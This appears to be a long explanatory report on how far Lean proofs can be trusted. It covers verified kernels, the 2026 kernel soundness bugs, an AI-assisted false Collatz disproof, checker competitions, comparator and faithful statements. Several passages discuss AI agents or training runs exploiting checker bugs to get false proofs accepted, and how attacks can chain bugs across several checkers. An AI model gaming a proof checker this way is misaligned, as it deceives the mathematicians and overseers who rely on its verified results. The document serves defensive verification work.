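- the treatment of inductive types and of the built-in operation that extracts a structure's fields
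- two conjectures about the typing rules that the verification relies on
- an experimental method for comparing universe levels
- the code that adds new definitions and theorems to the environment, the kernel's record of what it has admitted

Carneiro considers the last of these the most significant, because nobody can use the kernel without it. He proves that the program checks terms correctly against a fixed environment, but not that it builds the environment correctly.

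While trying to prove that one shortcut was safe, Carneiro found a counterexample that exposed a soundness bug in the real kernel, which its developers have since fixed. He also found a mistake in his own thesis, in the proof of unique typing, which says that any two types of the same term are definitionally equal. He had sorted typing derivations into numbered levels and assumed that substituting a level-j term into a level-i term gives a result at the higher of the two levels, but the result is only guaranteed to be at level i + j. Carneiro still believes unique typing holds but now lists it as a conjecture. The error doesn't affect the soundness of the logic, because he has another route to the set-theoretic model that avoids unique typing.

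The verification also rests on an assumption that is false as stated. Each expression stores a 20-bit number about its variables, and the proof assumes this number is always correct. It would be wrong for an expression whose number does not fit in 20 bits. The program crashes before it can build such an expression, but Lean's logic cannot express this.

### con-leche and con-ron

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains why Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, wrote another checker, con-leche, while Lean4Lean was still unfinished. In 2026, AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some users worried that an AI agent asked for a proof might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner considered this worry theoretical because he had not seen any agent do it unprompted, but he still wanted a checker whose acceptance was beyond doubt.

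His first attempt was a verifying checker rather than a verified one. A verified checker has one proof that covers every possible run, while a verifying checker produces a new proof for each run. On 30 July he asked Claude to modify nanoda, the Rust checker, so that it justified each of its steps in a small built-in system for set theory. If [e] is the set that a Lean expression e stands for, the program had to produce:

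```
[e] = [e']     whenever it treated e and e' as equal
[e] ∈ [t]      whenever it inferred that e has type t
```

After a few weeks the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use. Constructing the set-theoretic statements took a lot of bookkeeping, and the program had to repeat checks that an ordinary kernel can skip. For instance, before replacing `(fun x => b) a` with `b[x := a]`, it had to confirm that `a` belonged to the function's domain. In an ordinary kernel the typing rules already guarantee this, but it doesn't follow merely from the whole expression denoting a member of some set.

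Breitner abandoned the program but kept one component, which he announced on 17 August as a separate tool called lean-inductive-models. The tool replaces an inductive type with an equivalent construction from five basic types, and proves as ordinary Lean theorems that the construction obeys the same rules. This helps verification because the handling of inductive types is among the hardest parts of a checker to prove correct. Con-leche was ready by November, just in time for the community to use it on the Riemann Hypothesis proof.

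Breitner describes con-leche as formally verified. By his standard, a verified checker needs a proof that it will never accept a proof of a false statement. Such a proof would establish more than Lean4Lean's theorems, which connect the program to Lean's rules but not to the truth of the statements proved. It would also answer doubts about the rules, including those some people had about nested inductive types, though Breitner always thought these doubts were exaggerated.

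Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what Lean can prove about a checker for its own logic. Suppose a checker covers the whole logic and can accept every valid proof, given enough time and memory. If Lean could prove, with only its standard axioms, that this checker never accepts a proof of `False`, it would have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out if Lean is consistent. A soundness theorem must therefore either make a further assumption, such as the existence of enough inaccessible cardinals, or cover only proofs with a limited number of universe levels. Under the cardinal assumption, it would state that every theorem the checker accepts is true in the set-theoretic interpretation.

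A checker can satisfy a theorem of this kind and still refuse valid proofs. In Lean Kernel Arena's tests, con-leche rejected 94 of the 97 invalid proofs and declined to give a verdict on the other three. It accepted 144 of the 150 valid ones and declined six, including an 863-megabyte file called cedar. The Rust checker con-ron had the same totals and checked Mathlib in 9.55 minutes, a little over half con-leche's time. Neither gave a wrong verdict. However, a proof about a Lean program does not by itself cover a Rust program, so con-ron needs either its own proof or a proof that the two checkers always agree.

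Lean's developers also changed the logic itself, in a project called the Kernel Logic Renovation. Breitner says its purpose is to make checkers easier to write. Simpler rules should also make checkers easier to verify, but any change to the logic requires updating existing proofs about it, as happened with Carneiro's thesis when Lean 4 appeared.

### What a verified checker still leaves to trust

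Even a complete soundness theorem is about the checker as Lean's logic defines it, while the computer runs machine code that a compiler produced from that definition. Lean's compiler replaces some functions, such as multiplication, with faster native code. An annotation called `implemented_by` lets a programmer substitute different code for any function, so the program that runs may not be the one in the theorem. The operating system and the processor must also work correctly. Running the checker again on a different machine guards against random hardware faults, but not against a compiler error that affects every copy.

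The checker also has to read the exported Lean proof, a long text file in which numbered lines define names, universe levels and expressions. If its parser misreads a line, the checker may correctly verify a different theorem. A soundness theorem about data already in memory doesn't rule this out. Parsers do differ in what they accept. The Arena includes two valid files of about 300 bytes, level-index-out-of-order and sparse-name-index, that the official kernel accepts but con-leche, con-ron and nanoda all decline.

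Finally, people have to read the soundness theorem, including its definitions of what it means for the program to accept a proof and for a statement to be true. If the definition of truth mistakenly made every proposition true, the theorem would be easy to prove and would guarantee nothing. No checker can examine these definitions for people, but they are much shorter than the proof, so experts can examine them closely.

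Jason Rute wrote in the *Zulip Chat Archive* in May 2025 that even if someone formally verified a proposed tool for checking untrusted proofs, very cautious users could trust the tool only as far as they trusted everything it runs on.

### Is it circular to verify a Lean checker in Lean?

If Lean accepts false proofs, it might also accept a false proof that con-leche is correct. This objection holds for the logic, because inconsistent rules could be used to prove any checker correct, including a broken one. Confidence in Lean's rules therefore has to come from the comparison with set theory, not from verification in Lean.

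The objection is much weaker against ordinary programming errors. The correctness proof is a single, fixed piece of Lean code that other checkers can verify. The Arena's tests include a 669-megabyte file named con-leche, presumably an export of the project, which the C++ kernel, nanoda and Lean4Lean all accept. Once the correctness proof has passed, its guarantee covers every proof that con-leche later checks, including proofs by an AI system searching for bugs. Trying to prove code correct can also expose errors in it. Carneiro found the kernel bug because he could not prove a theorem about the kernel that was in fact false.

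A proof in a different system would answer the objection more fully. Bresolin and Mamino suggest formalising Carneiro's interpretation in Isabelle/ZF, a proof assistant based on set theory. This would produce a Lean checker verified without Lean and a way to translate Lean proofs of second-order arithmetic into set-theoretic proofs that Isabelle could check. They call the work nontrivial and leave open whether such a translator would be practical.

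## Whether the checking program is correct

Neither Carneiro's proofs nor Breitner's cover the official kernel, which is an ordinary C++ program. A programming error in the kernel could make it accept a proof that Lean's rules forbid. Such errors are called soundness bugs, and the worst allow a proof of `False`, from which every other statement follows.

For many years people found very few bugs in Lean's kernel, according to Breitner. One, found in 2022, was in the kernel's arithmetic on large numbers. But between 22 July and 21 August 2026, Lean's developers published four releases that fixed kernel bugs.

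### The bugs of summer 2026

Patrick Hulin found the first of these bugs with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Lean version 4.32.1 fixed it on 22 July. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), a malicious meta program could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem. A meta program is Lean code that runs while Lean processes a file, as tactics do. The bug added little to what an attacker could do, because a meta program running in the same process as the kernel already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

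A more serious bug followed six days later. The kernel did not type-check some arguments of certain nested inductive types. According to the release notes for Lean 4.32.2, this bug could be exploited even against comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

The developers then reviewed the surrounding code. The Lean 4.33.0 release notes, of 10 August, list twelve changes, including the two fixes above. They classify five as fixes for soundness problems and a sixth as a possible one. The rest are mostly precautions. Two of the five problems could affect someone who relied on comparator without an external checker: the bug with nested types and a failure to recognise that some universe levels might turn out to be `Prop`.

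Three more reports came from Daniel Selsam at OpenAI, who used the company's internal models. The Lean release notes for version 4.33.1, of 21 August, describe all three:

- The kernel remembered which expressions it had found equal and joined these results into chains. Its equality test is not transitive, so the answer to one question could depend on which questions it had answered before. An OpenAI agent turned this into two different proofs of `False`.
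- One function decides whether a term is a proposition. For some malformed terms it answered "no" when it should have rejected them, and the kernel then skipped a safeguard.
- The Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, counts the references to each object in memory. The counter could overflow on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. This corrupted the memory, and an attacker could extend the damage into a proof of `False`.

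According to the Lean release notes for version 4.34.0, all three need deliberately constructed input, so they matter to people who check proofs from an untrusted source and not to a project that only compiles its own code. As additional safeguards, the kernel now checks the recursors it generates and refuses to compute numbers that take up more than 128 MB. Lean also requires a newer version of GMP, its library for arithmetic on large whole numbers, because older versions could give wrong results in rare cases.

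A repaired kernel can recheck old proofs. The official kernel of version 4.35.0, which contains all these fixes, accepts all of Mathlib in the Lean Kernel Arena's tests, so the tested copy of the library does not depend on any of the fixed bugs.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old, is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and multiplying it by 3 and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

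On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and nanoda, the main external checker for Lean, accepted it.

skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length from Leonardo de Moura's postmortem, which explains how both programs went wrong. The proof exploited the bug with nested inductive types. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of `False` and reported the problem, and the developers had a fix ready an hour later. Lean's usual front end would have caught the faulty term, but the proof bypassed it by using a meta program to send the definition straight to the kernel.

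Nanoda did not have this bug and checked the part of the proof that the official kernel skipped. But Kumar had used a week-old version, which had an unrelated bug in how it checked the extraction of a field from a structure. Because of this, it wrongly accepted an expression in the part that the official kernel skipped. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and the current version no longer had it.

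Two unrelated bugs became known within about a week of each other. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had only just become available, which would explain why several people found them around the same time.

### Why bug counts do not rank the checkers

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6, with hints from experts, to look for soundness bugs in several kernels, including nanoda, Lean4Lean, and the kernels of Rocq and Lean. A search like this can prove that a bug exists, but the number of bugs it finds in each program is a poor way to compare them. The hints steer the model towards some kinds of mistake and away from others, and a larger program has more code to search. A port also repeats mistakes from the original, so the same mistake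 can count twice.

The number of known soundness bugs in a prover also depends on how hard people look for them. A prover that nobody attacks will have few known bugs, whether or not it is well written. In a Hacker News discussion of the Collatz episode, one commenter claimed that Lean has had the most soundness bugs of any prover because of its advanced features. That may be true, but several people had just spent a summer using strong AI models to look for bugs in Lean.

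### The Lean Kernel Arena

An external checker reads an exported proof in its own process, so the meta programs that produced the proof are no longer running and cannot tamper with the check. Breitner reported in the *Zulip Chat Archive* that the Arena had five separate checkers in February 2026, three of which he described as serious, complete implementations. By late November it listed 36. Most are written in Rust or Lean, but others are in Haskell, COBOL, TeX and x86 assembly.

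In the late November round, the Lean Kernel Arena tested the checkers on the 97 invalid proofs, the 150 valid proofs and 30 corner cases. A checker can accept, reject or decline each file, and the Arena counts a crash or a timeout as declining. It ranks the checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid proofs they reject, and then by speed. Scores from different rounds are not comparable because the tests, the checkers and the version of Lean all change.

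The official kernel gave the right answer on all 247 tests that have a right answer. Of the 36 checkers, 27 accepted no invalid proofs, and the other nine each accepted between one and six. Nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs, but according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, the Arena cannot distinguish nanoda's rejections from its other failures, so some of the 97 may be other failures. Such failures would still keep false theorems out.

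A perfect score shows that a checker is free of known mistakes, but it is weaker evidence that the checker has no others. Many of the invalid tests target particular mistakes, and some of their names closely match bugs from the summer. Developers can see the tests and correct their programs until they pass. In early July, for example, the official kernel still had the nested-types bug, but it could have earned a perfect score on any set of tests that lacked a file for that bug.

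### How much a second checker adds

Suppose a mistaken proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the official kernel because of a bug, and the same chance of getting past nanoda. These rates are invented for the example. If the two programs fail independently, the chance that both accept the proof is

```
1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000
```

and a third independent checker would reduce it to one in a billion. This is the argument for external checkers in its simplest form. It needs only mediocre programs, as long as their mistakes are unrelated.

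Without the assumption of independence, the formula is

```
P(both accept) = P(kernel accepts) × P(nanoda accepts, given that the kernel does)
```

The second factor is the probability that nanoda fails on a false proof that has already fooled the kernel. The summer's bugs give a rough idea of its size. Lean's release notes indicate how nanoda fared with five of them:

| Fault in Lean | Fixed | Effect on nanoda |
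|---|---|---|
| Unchecked arguments in nested types | 28 July | Not affected |
| Universe levels that might be `Prop` | 10 August | Not affected |
| Equality answers that depended on earlier questions | 21 August | Rejected both exploits |
| Wrong answer about what is a proposition | 21 August | Accepted the false proof |
| Overflow in the runtime's counter | 21 August | Not affected |

Nanoda shared one of the five faults and caught the other four. If that rate held in general, the chance that both programs accept a mistaken proof would be 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in a million. Five cases are far too few to establish a rate, but they make it hard to believe that Nanoda would accept only about 1 in 1,000 of the mistaken proofs that the first program accepts.

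Programs by different authors can share mistakes because they implement the same rules, some of which are easy to get wrong. In the Arena, six of the nine checkers that accepted any invalid proof accepted the same one, a 32-kilobyte file named rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested. Some of the six are evidently variants of one another, but they belong to four differently named projects. One checker from each project, nanoclo, vow-lean-kernel, lazylean and metalean-slow, accepted two, two, three and four of the 97 invalid files respectively. If each checker's mistakes fell on random files, the chance of all four accepting the same file would be about 1 in 19,000. Choosing the four after seeing the results makes the overlap look less likely than it was, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. More probably, the file tests something that programmers tend to overlook, or some of the projects borrowed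 from each other.

Two checkers are more likely to share bugs if one copies the other's code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that Lean4Lean is modelled on the C++ kernel, so it probably shares some of that kernel's bugs and is "not really an independent implementation". Lean4Lean did have the nested-types bug, because its treatment of inductive types is ported from the C++ kernel. But Lean's developers believe that it did not have the bug about propositions, which nanoda shared. How independent two checkers are therefore depends on which part of the program contains the bug.

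Checkers can also share underlying code. Lean4Lean and con-leche are written in Lean and use its runtime, so an overflow in the runtime's counter could affect both, but not a checker written in Rust. Con-leche's correctness proof doesn't rule out this problem because it doesn't cover the runtime. Anyone choosing two checkers does better if one is written in a different language from the other and has its own arithmetic.

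### Proofs that attack several checkers at once

The calculation so far concerns proofs that are wrong by accident. An attacker instead looks for a bug first and then writes a false proof that exploits it. For each checker, the relevant probability is therefore the chance that it contains a bug the attacker can find, which may be high even if hardly any ordinary proof would trigger that bug.

Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 2 chance of finding an exploitable bug in each checker, and the bugs are unrelated. If the attacker can combine the bugs in one proof, the chance of getting past two checkers is 1/4, compared with one in a million for the accidental error above. Each additional checker only halves the risk, so with five checkers it is still 1/32, or about 3%.

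The Collatz proof easily combined a bug in the official kernel with one in nanoda, although one might expect a second checker to catch a trick that gets past the first. The official kernel did not check one part of the proof, so that part could contain whatever was needed to make nanoda accept the proof. The Lean release notes for version 4.32.2 attribute this to the nature of the kernel bug. Any bug that leaves part of a proof unchecked creates the same opportunity to exploit a bug in another checker.

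De Moura concludes in the postmortem that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs, but that users need current versions of both. The advice about versions is sound, since an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof. But independent checking is more reliable against accidents than against attacks. A person with AI help produced this proof, and searching for bugs gets easier as models improve. A verified checker is a better defence because it has no such bugs wherever its correctness proof applies.

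Frequent updates also carry a risk. A commenter on Hacker News argued that if everyone must download the latest checker, the channel that distributes it is the obvious target for a model trying to get a false proof accepted. The commenter expected attacks on that channel to be much more common than soundness bugs.

### Whether AI systems exploit such bugs unasked

De Moura says that AI systems sometimes exploit implementation bugs during training. Breitner has not seen an agent attack Lean unprompted and knows only of publicity stunts in which a person made an agent look sneaky.

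Both can be right, because a model in training and a finished agent are in different situations. During training, a system may make millions of attempts. If one happened to exploit a bug, the reward would make similar attempts more likely, even though nobody had asked for them and the model did not plan to deceive anyone. An agent given one theorem to prove gets no such feedback from thousands of earlier tries. Breitner's observation is reassuring about the large proofs that agents have written so far, but it is weak evidence of what a long training run against a faulty checker would produce.

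A mathematician who receives a proof can run several checkers once and wait for the result. A laboratory training a model needs a verdict on every attempt, so it has a reason to use only one fast checker. It can still recheck a sample of the accepted proofs with a second program, and a disagreement would expose a bug before the model had learned much from it.

### How much code belongs in the kernel

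Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a different lesson from the Collatz episode than de Moura. He begins his Machine Logic blog post, *Why is it all in the kernel?*, by saying he doesn't want to gloat. People have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, he writes, and for all he knows someone will discover a monstrous one tomorrow. He objects to how much work Lean's kernel does.

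Isabelle belongs to a tradition that goes back to Edinburgh LCF, a system from the 1970s. *50 years of proof assistants* (Paulson, 2025) describes LCF as a program in the language ML with a kernel inside an abstract type, which is a type whose values only certain functions can create. The values were theorems and the functions were the rules of inference, so a tactic could obtain a theorem only by having the kernel apply a rule to axioms or existing theorems. The system didn't need to keep a proof term afterwards.

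A kernel of this kind can be very small. Commenters on Hacker News pointed to HOL Light, a system in the same tradition, whose kernel is about 500 lines in a single file, while Lean's is a directory of C++ files. HOL Light's kernel does almost no computation; users define recursive functions in ordinary code outside the kernel and derive their equations step by step. Lean's kernel evaluates such functions itself, so it must also contain the rules for inductive types and recursors. One commenter quoted Paulson as saying that only systems with proof objects (proof terms, in Lean's case) seem to need everything in the kernel.

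The summer's bugs give this argument some support, because several were in the code for inductive types, and a kernel without that code could not have them. Breitner agrees that the bookkeeping in that code is complicated enough to make bugs more likely.

Proof terms have the advantage that someone else can check them. De Moura calls the Collatz bug an implementation error, not a hole in Lean's theory, and the Lean FRO has responded by promising more hardening, tests and independent kernels. Checking a proof with an independent kernel requires a complete proof to give it. If a system keeps no proof terms, a doubter can rerun the original proof scripts, but that uses the same kernel again. The LCF design also relies on the programming language to protect the abstract type, and a commenter noted that even Rust's type system has known holes.

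The two approaches can be combined. Breitner's lean-inductive-models builds inductive types from basic ones, much as provers in the LCF tradition do, and still produces Lean proofs that any checker can read. It caught both exploits that OpenAI's agent built from the equality bug. The Arena entry ind-models, presumably based on this tool, answered all 247 tests correctly and checked Mathlib in 36.0 minutes, slightly longer than the official kernel took. If that result is typical, developers could move much of the complicated code out of the kernel without slowing checking much.

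### Faults outside the kernel

Most bugs in Lean do not affect soundness. In July and August the developers also fixed bugs in `grind`, a tactic that searches for proofs automatically. One of these bugs had caused `grind` to produce an incorrect proof, but the kernel rejected the proof, so the only harm was a confusing error message.

In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits reported a more serious fault. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows a few lines of Lean that appear to prove the theorem in an instant, whereas the proof by Anthropic's model took 13 million lines. The firm was using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review when it found the fault in a low-level function that extracts part of a string. For certain extreme inputs, the compiled version of the function gave a different answer from its definition in Lean's logic.

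When compiled code and the definition it implements give different answers, a proof can derive a contradiction only by using both. Ordinary Lean proofs never run compiled code, so they use only the definition. The false proof also used `native_decide`, which relies on compiled code. The kernel followed its rules by accepting the compiled code's result as an extra axiom and recording it. Trail of Bits therefore states that this was not a kernel soundness bug.

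Lean's developers had a fix for the memory problem about 90 minutes after the report and merged it within roughly three hours. The mismatch between the two versions of the function took five days to fix. In the meantime, anyone could have detected the false proof by listing the axioms it used, which were the three standard ones and a fourth that named `native_decide`. A bug in the kernel itself might not show up in that list.

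## Whether the proof file is what it appears to be

A correct kernel checks only the proof terms that reach it, using whatever definitions and axioms the file and its imports supply. A Lean file can therefore build without errors and still not establish its main theorem. The proof may depend on an unproved lemma, the file may have changed the meaning of a symbol in the statement, or code in the file may have prevented the theorem from reaching the kernel. Lean's manual describes four increasingly strict checks that guard against such problems.

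### Honest and malicious proofs

How strict a check needs to be depends on where the proof came from. The manual calls a proof honest if its author was trying to produce a valid one. An honest proof may contain mistakes, and its tactics may have bugs, but none of its code is there only to get around the system, for instance by switching off the kernel. Malicious code is written to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system.

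Under the manual's definition, AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed count as malicious. This is a precaution and doesn't imply that the AI system intends to deceive anyone, since training alone can teach a model to exploit a flaw (Rute, 2025, *A better Lean checker*). The longest machine-written proofs almost always meet the definition. For example, no one is going to review all of Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so it needs the strictest check, however honest the people who released it are.

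### Tick marks and an unfinished lemma

In everyday work, people rely on two blue tick marks that the editor shows beside a finished theorem. The marks mean the kernel has accepted a proof of the statement from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. Building the file from the command line without errors or warnings gives the same assurance. This check catches missing steps and any `sorry` in the theorem's own proof, and protects against accidental bugs in tactics. Relying on it means assuming that whoever wrote the imported libraries was honest, that the theorems in them mean what they appear to mean, and that nobody has declared an unsound axiom.

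The marks appear even when the gap is in an earlier lemma:

```
theorem odd_prime (n : ℕ) (h : Odd n) (h1 : 1 < n) : Nat.Prime n := by
  sorry

theorem nine_prime : Nat.Prime 9 :=
  odd_prime 9 (by decide) (by decide)
```

The lemma `odd_prime` states that every odd number above 1 is prime, and it has `sorry` instead of a proof. The theorem `nine_prime` applies the lemma to 9, which is 3 × 3, using the tactic `decide` to confirm that 9 is odd and greater than 1. Lean prints a warning at the lemma, but the false theorem still gets its tick marks. The theorem's own proof has no gap, because the kernel takes the lemma's statement as given. In a large project the lemma could be in another file, and someone reading only the main theorem would see nothing wrong.

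### Listing the axioms

The next check is the command `#print axioms nine_prime`, which lists every axiom the theorem depends on, including those behind the lemmas it uses. Lean records each `sorry` as an axiom named `sorryAx`. The list includes `sorryAx`, so a proof is missing somewhere. Running the same command on each lemma in turn traces the gap to `odd_prime`.

The axiom list for an ordinary finished proof contains no axioms beyond `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. A theorem that depends on any other axiom holds only if that axiom is acceptable. An additional axiom is not always a defect. Rute notes that some problems in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics test problems, use axioms.

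The listing catches gaps and extra axioms at any depth, but it is reliable only if the libraries are not malicious. The command that prints the list is part of Lean's user interface, not the kernel, so it may have its own bugs. Niels Voss pointed out in the discussion of Rute's proposal that Lean code can change what the command does.

A clean axiom list does not guarantee that the symbols in the statement have their usual meaning. Rute gives a two-line example in which Lean accepts 1 + 0 = 0 because the file redefines the plus sign as multiplication. The kernel's check is correct, since 1 × 0 = 0. The theorem uses no suspicious axiom, and Lean displays it with an ordinary plus sign.

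### Replaying stored proofs

When Lean builds a project, it saves definitions and proof terms in compiled `.olean` files. lean4checker reads these files and rechecks their contents with the kernel, without rerunning the tactics. With the `--fresh` option, it rechecks everything the theorem depends on. Without that option, the user can choose to trust some libraries without rechecking them, which is faster.

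Replaying catches theorems that got into Lean's records without passing the kernel. A bug in how Lean manages the kernel's state can let one in, for example when Lean processes several proofs in parallel. A metaprogram can also add an unchecked theorem on purpose. The manual recommends that projects run lean4checker in their automated tests, partly to deter simple attacks.

lean4checker assumes that the stored files are well formed and does not validate their format, so an attacker could tamper with them. Tactics and other metaprograms can also do anything on the user's computer that an ordinary program can. If building a malicious library compromises the machine, no later check on that machine can be trusted.

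lean4checker also does not check whether a file proves the theorem the user wanted. Rute describes a bug, discovered shortly before his proposal, in which everyday tactics inside a proof caused Lean to leave the theorem out of its records. He disagreed with people who said that lean4checker would have caught this, because the program does not check that a particular theorem exists. It would also miss the other two faults described above, because on every replay the kernel accepts both `nine_prime`, which depends on `sorryAx`, and Rute's redefined plus sign.

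### How comparator works

Rute proposed an official tool to compare a submitted proof with a reference statement written by someone else. Volunteers had already built two such programs, a course autograder by Rob Lewis and SafeVerify. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, the latter also checks proofs for a service that pays bounties for theorems. The Lean FRO has since developed a tool called comparator, with feedback from the team behind AIMO, a series of mathematics competitions for AI systems.

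The user writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file called the challenge, with `sorry` as the proof. Whoever claims to have proved the theorem supplies a second file, the solution, with the same statement and a real proof. A settings file names the theorems to check and the permitted axioms. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, sets out what happens next:

1. Comparator builds the challenge in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which a program can read the computer's files but write to hardly anything outside the project's build folder.
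2. It exports the resulting definitions and proof terms in a plain format, again inside a sandbox. The export is inert: it contains no tactics or other code to run.
3. It builds and exports the solution in the same way. Any malicious code in the submission can run only here, inside the sandbox.
4. It confirms that the solution states the same theorem as the challenge, and that every definition the statement uses is the same in both exports.
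5. It compares the axioms behind the proof with the permitted list.
6. It replays the exported solution through the official kernel, and also through nanoda if the user has enabled it.

If all six steps succeed, the solution proves the statement in the challenge, uses only permitted axioms, and has passed the kernel. The proof of `nine_prime` fails at step 5, because `sorryAx` is not a permitted axiom. Rute's example fails at step 4, because its plus sign and the one in the challenge have different definitions. A theorem that Lean left out of its records also fails at step 4, because the solution's export does not contain it.

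Comparator never loads `.olean` files into its own memory, since a sophisticated attacker could use a corrupted one to attack the program that reads it. It runs the official kernel in its own process, however. The developers consider this safe because the worst outcome at that stage is that the kernel accepts a bad proof, and an attacker who can cause that could also do it if the kernel ran in a separate process.

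Some challenges also leave a definition for the solver to fill in. A simple one asks for a number and a proof that it is greater than 37, and comparator accepts 38. But comparator cannot check whether an answer is of the intended kind. In an example from the documentation, a challenge asks whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true. The solver is supposed to answer `True` or `False` and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to that answer. A solver could instead give the hypothesis itself as the answer, and the proof would be trivial because every statement is equivalent to itself. A person or another program therefore has to inspect every answer of this type.

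### What comparator still assumes

The manual for Lean 4.32 lists the assumptions that remain when a user follows its strictest procedure:

- Lean's logic is sound.
- Comparator's own code is correct.
- The sandbox is secure.
- No bug affects all the checkers at once.
- The challenge states the intended theorem, without human error or misleading notation.

The assumption about bugs has failed at least once, when the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture got past both the official kernel and an outdated nanoda. It is still weaker than the assumption it replaced. An edition of Lean's manual from before version 4.29 describes a version of comparator that used only the official kernel, so a single kernel bug could have let a false proof through. That edition mentions only proof marketplaces and competitions with large rewards as situations that call for comparator. The newer manual adds "unaligned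 AI", meaning AI systems whose goals conflict with those of their users.

Other conditions concern how the user runs the tool. The project's build settings and everything the challenge imports must be trustworthy. The user must not have compiled the submission beforehand, because its code could have altered the challenge file. The user also must not run comparator with administrator rights. The sandbox also depends on the operating system and the hardware. The command the documentation recommends works around a known weakness in the sandboxing program, and the developers expect Linux 7.1 to fix that weakness.

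### Proofs by native evaluation

Some proofs depend on a calculation that is too slow for the kernel, such as a search through ten million cases. The tactic `native_decide` handles these by native evaluation, in which Lean compiles the calculation into machine code and runs it. If the result is "true", Lean adds an axiom stating that result, and the kernel uses the axiom without repeating the calculation.

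Anyone who relies on such a proof has to trust much more than the kernel. Lean's compiler must translate the search correctly, and every function that has a faster replacement in compiled code must give exactly the same answers as its definition in the logic. Voss estimated that Lean has hundreds of such replacements and thought it very unlikely that all of them were correct. One wrong answer can be enough to prove a false theorem. The faulty string function that Trail of Bits found is an example, and the firm published a screenshot showing blue tick marks beside its false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Trail of Bits, the fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

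The manual treats native evaluation as generally trustworthy when it is confined to an honest tactic such as `bv_decide`, which proves statements about fixed-length strings of bits. In that case, the extra code to trust is fixed and people have vetted it. If native evaluation is unrestricted, the user must also trust any compiled code that a library substitutes for a function.

Up to version 4.28, every proof by native evaluation listed the same extra axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since version 4.29, `native_decide` and `bv_decide` have instead added a separate axiom for each calculation, according to Lean's manual for version 4.31. A reader can now count the results a proof takes from compiled code, but the only evidence for each result is still that a compiled program produced it.

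External checkers do not have Lean's compiler, so they cannot repeat calculations done by native evaluation. Comparator rejects a proof that relies on these calculations if only the three standard axioms are permitted. A user could also permit the axioms that native evaluation adds, but would then be trusting the calculations without an external check. The manual advises against native evaluation in any proof that needs this level of checking.

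### Where the strictest check is practical

Comparator suits checking a limited number of finished proofs. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems uses it to verify submitted proofs of hard theorems, most of which have known informal proofs. According to the benchmark's documentation, Reservoir's *lean eval*, solvers write in submission files and leave the organisers' problem statement and settings alone. Solutions may use three outside libraries that the problem statements may not, so an error in one of those libraries can't change what a problem means. Reservoir's *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder* describes a program for marking students' work that now confirms its verdicts with comparator.

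Building and replaying every submission in isolation takes time. Axiom Math, an AI company, offers a faster checker, *verify_proof*, that trusts the Lean environment in which the proof runs. The company warns that a sufficiently creative adversary could use metaprograms to make an invalid proof look valid. It does not expect to fix this and refers people with untrusted code to slower, isolated tools.

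Training makes the trade-off harder. In the discussion that Rute started, Chris Bailey argued that a full replay is suitable for a high-profile result but not for an AI training loop. A laboratory could train with a fast checker and still run comparator on the proofs it publishes. This would keep bad proofs from being published, but the model could still learn to exploit a flaw in the fast checker during training.

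## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Comparator can confirm that a proof establishes the theorem in the challenge file, but someone has to write that file correctly. A formal statement is faithful if it expresses the intended meaning of the informal problem. The kernel's input doesn't include the informal problem, so the kernel will accept a valid proof of an unfaithful statement, as will every correct external checker.

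Mistakes of this kind can happen without an attacker. When a reader of the blog Computational Complexity asked how much certainty a Lean certificate gives, another replied that Lean's bugs seem to matter only in adversarial examples, and that a Lean proof is more likely to fail because the problem was coded wrongly. A third reader objected to the blog's remark that people no longer need to write Lean themselves, arguing that someone who doesn't know Lean can't tell what the AI has formalised.

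### How a statement goes wrong

Some symbols have a slightly different meaning in Lean than in ordinary mathematics. Lean accepts both of these theorems:

```
theorem minus_one  : ∃ n : ℕ, n - 1 = n := ⟨0, rfl⟩
theorem reciprocal : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

The first states that some natural number is equal to itself minus 1, and the second that some real number has the reciprocal 0. Both are false in ordinary arithmetic but true in Lean, where a function must return a value for every input of the right type. Since ℕ has no negative numbers, subtraction stops at zero and 0 - 1 is 0. Similarly, Mathlib sets x / 0 to 0. These conventions cause no contradiction, because the usual laws carry an extra hypothesis where they need one. For instance, the theorem that x / x = 1 requires x ≠ 0. But the conventions do mislead translators. For example, division in ℕ rounds down, so the fraction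 1/2 in a formula becomes 0 if Lean interprets 1 and 2 as natural numbers.

A theorem can also be empty because nothing satisfies its hypotheses:

```
theorem descending (f : ℕ → ℕ)
    (h : ∀ n, f (n + 1) < f n) : f 0 = 17
```

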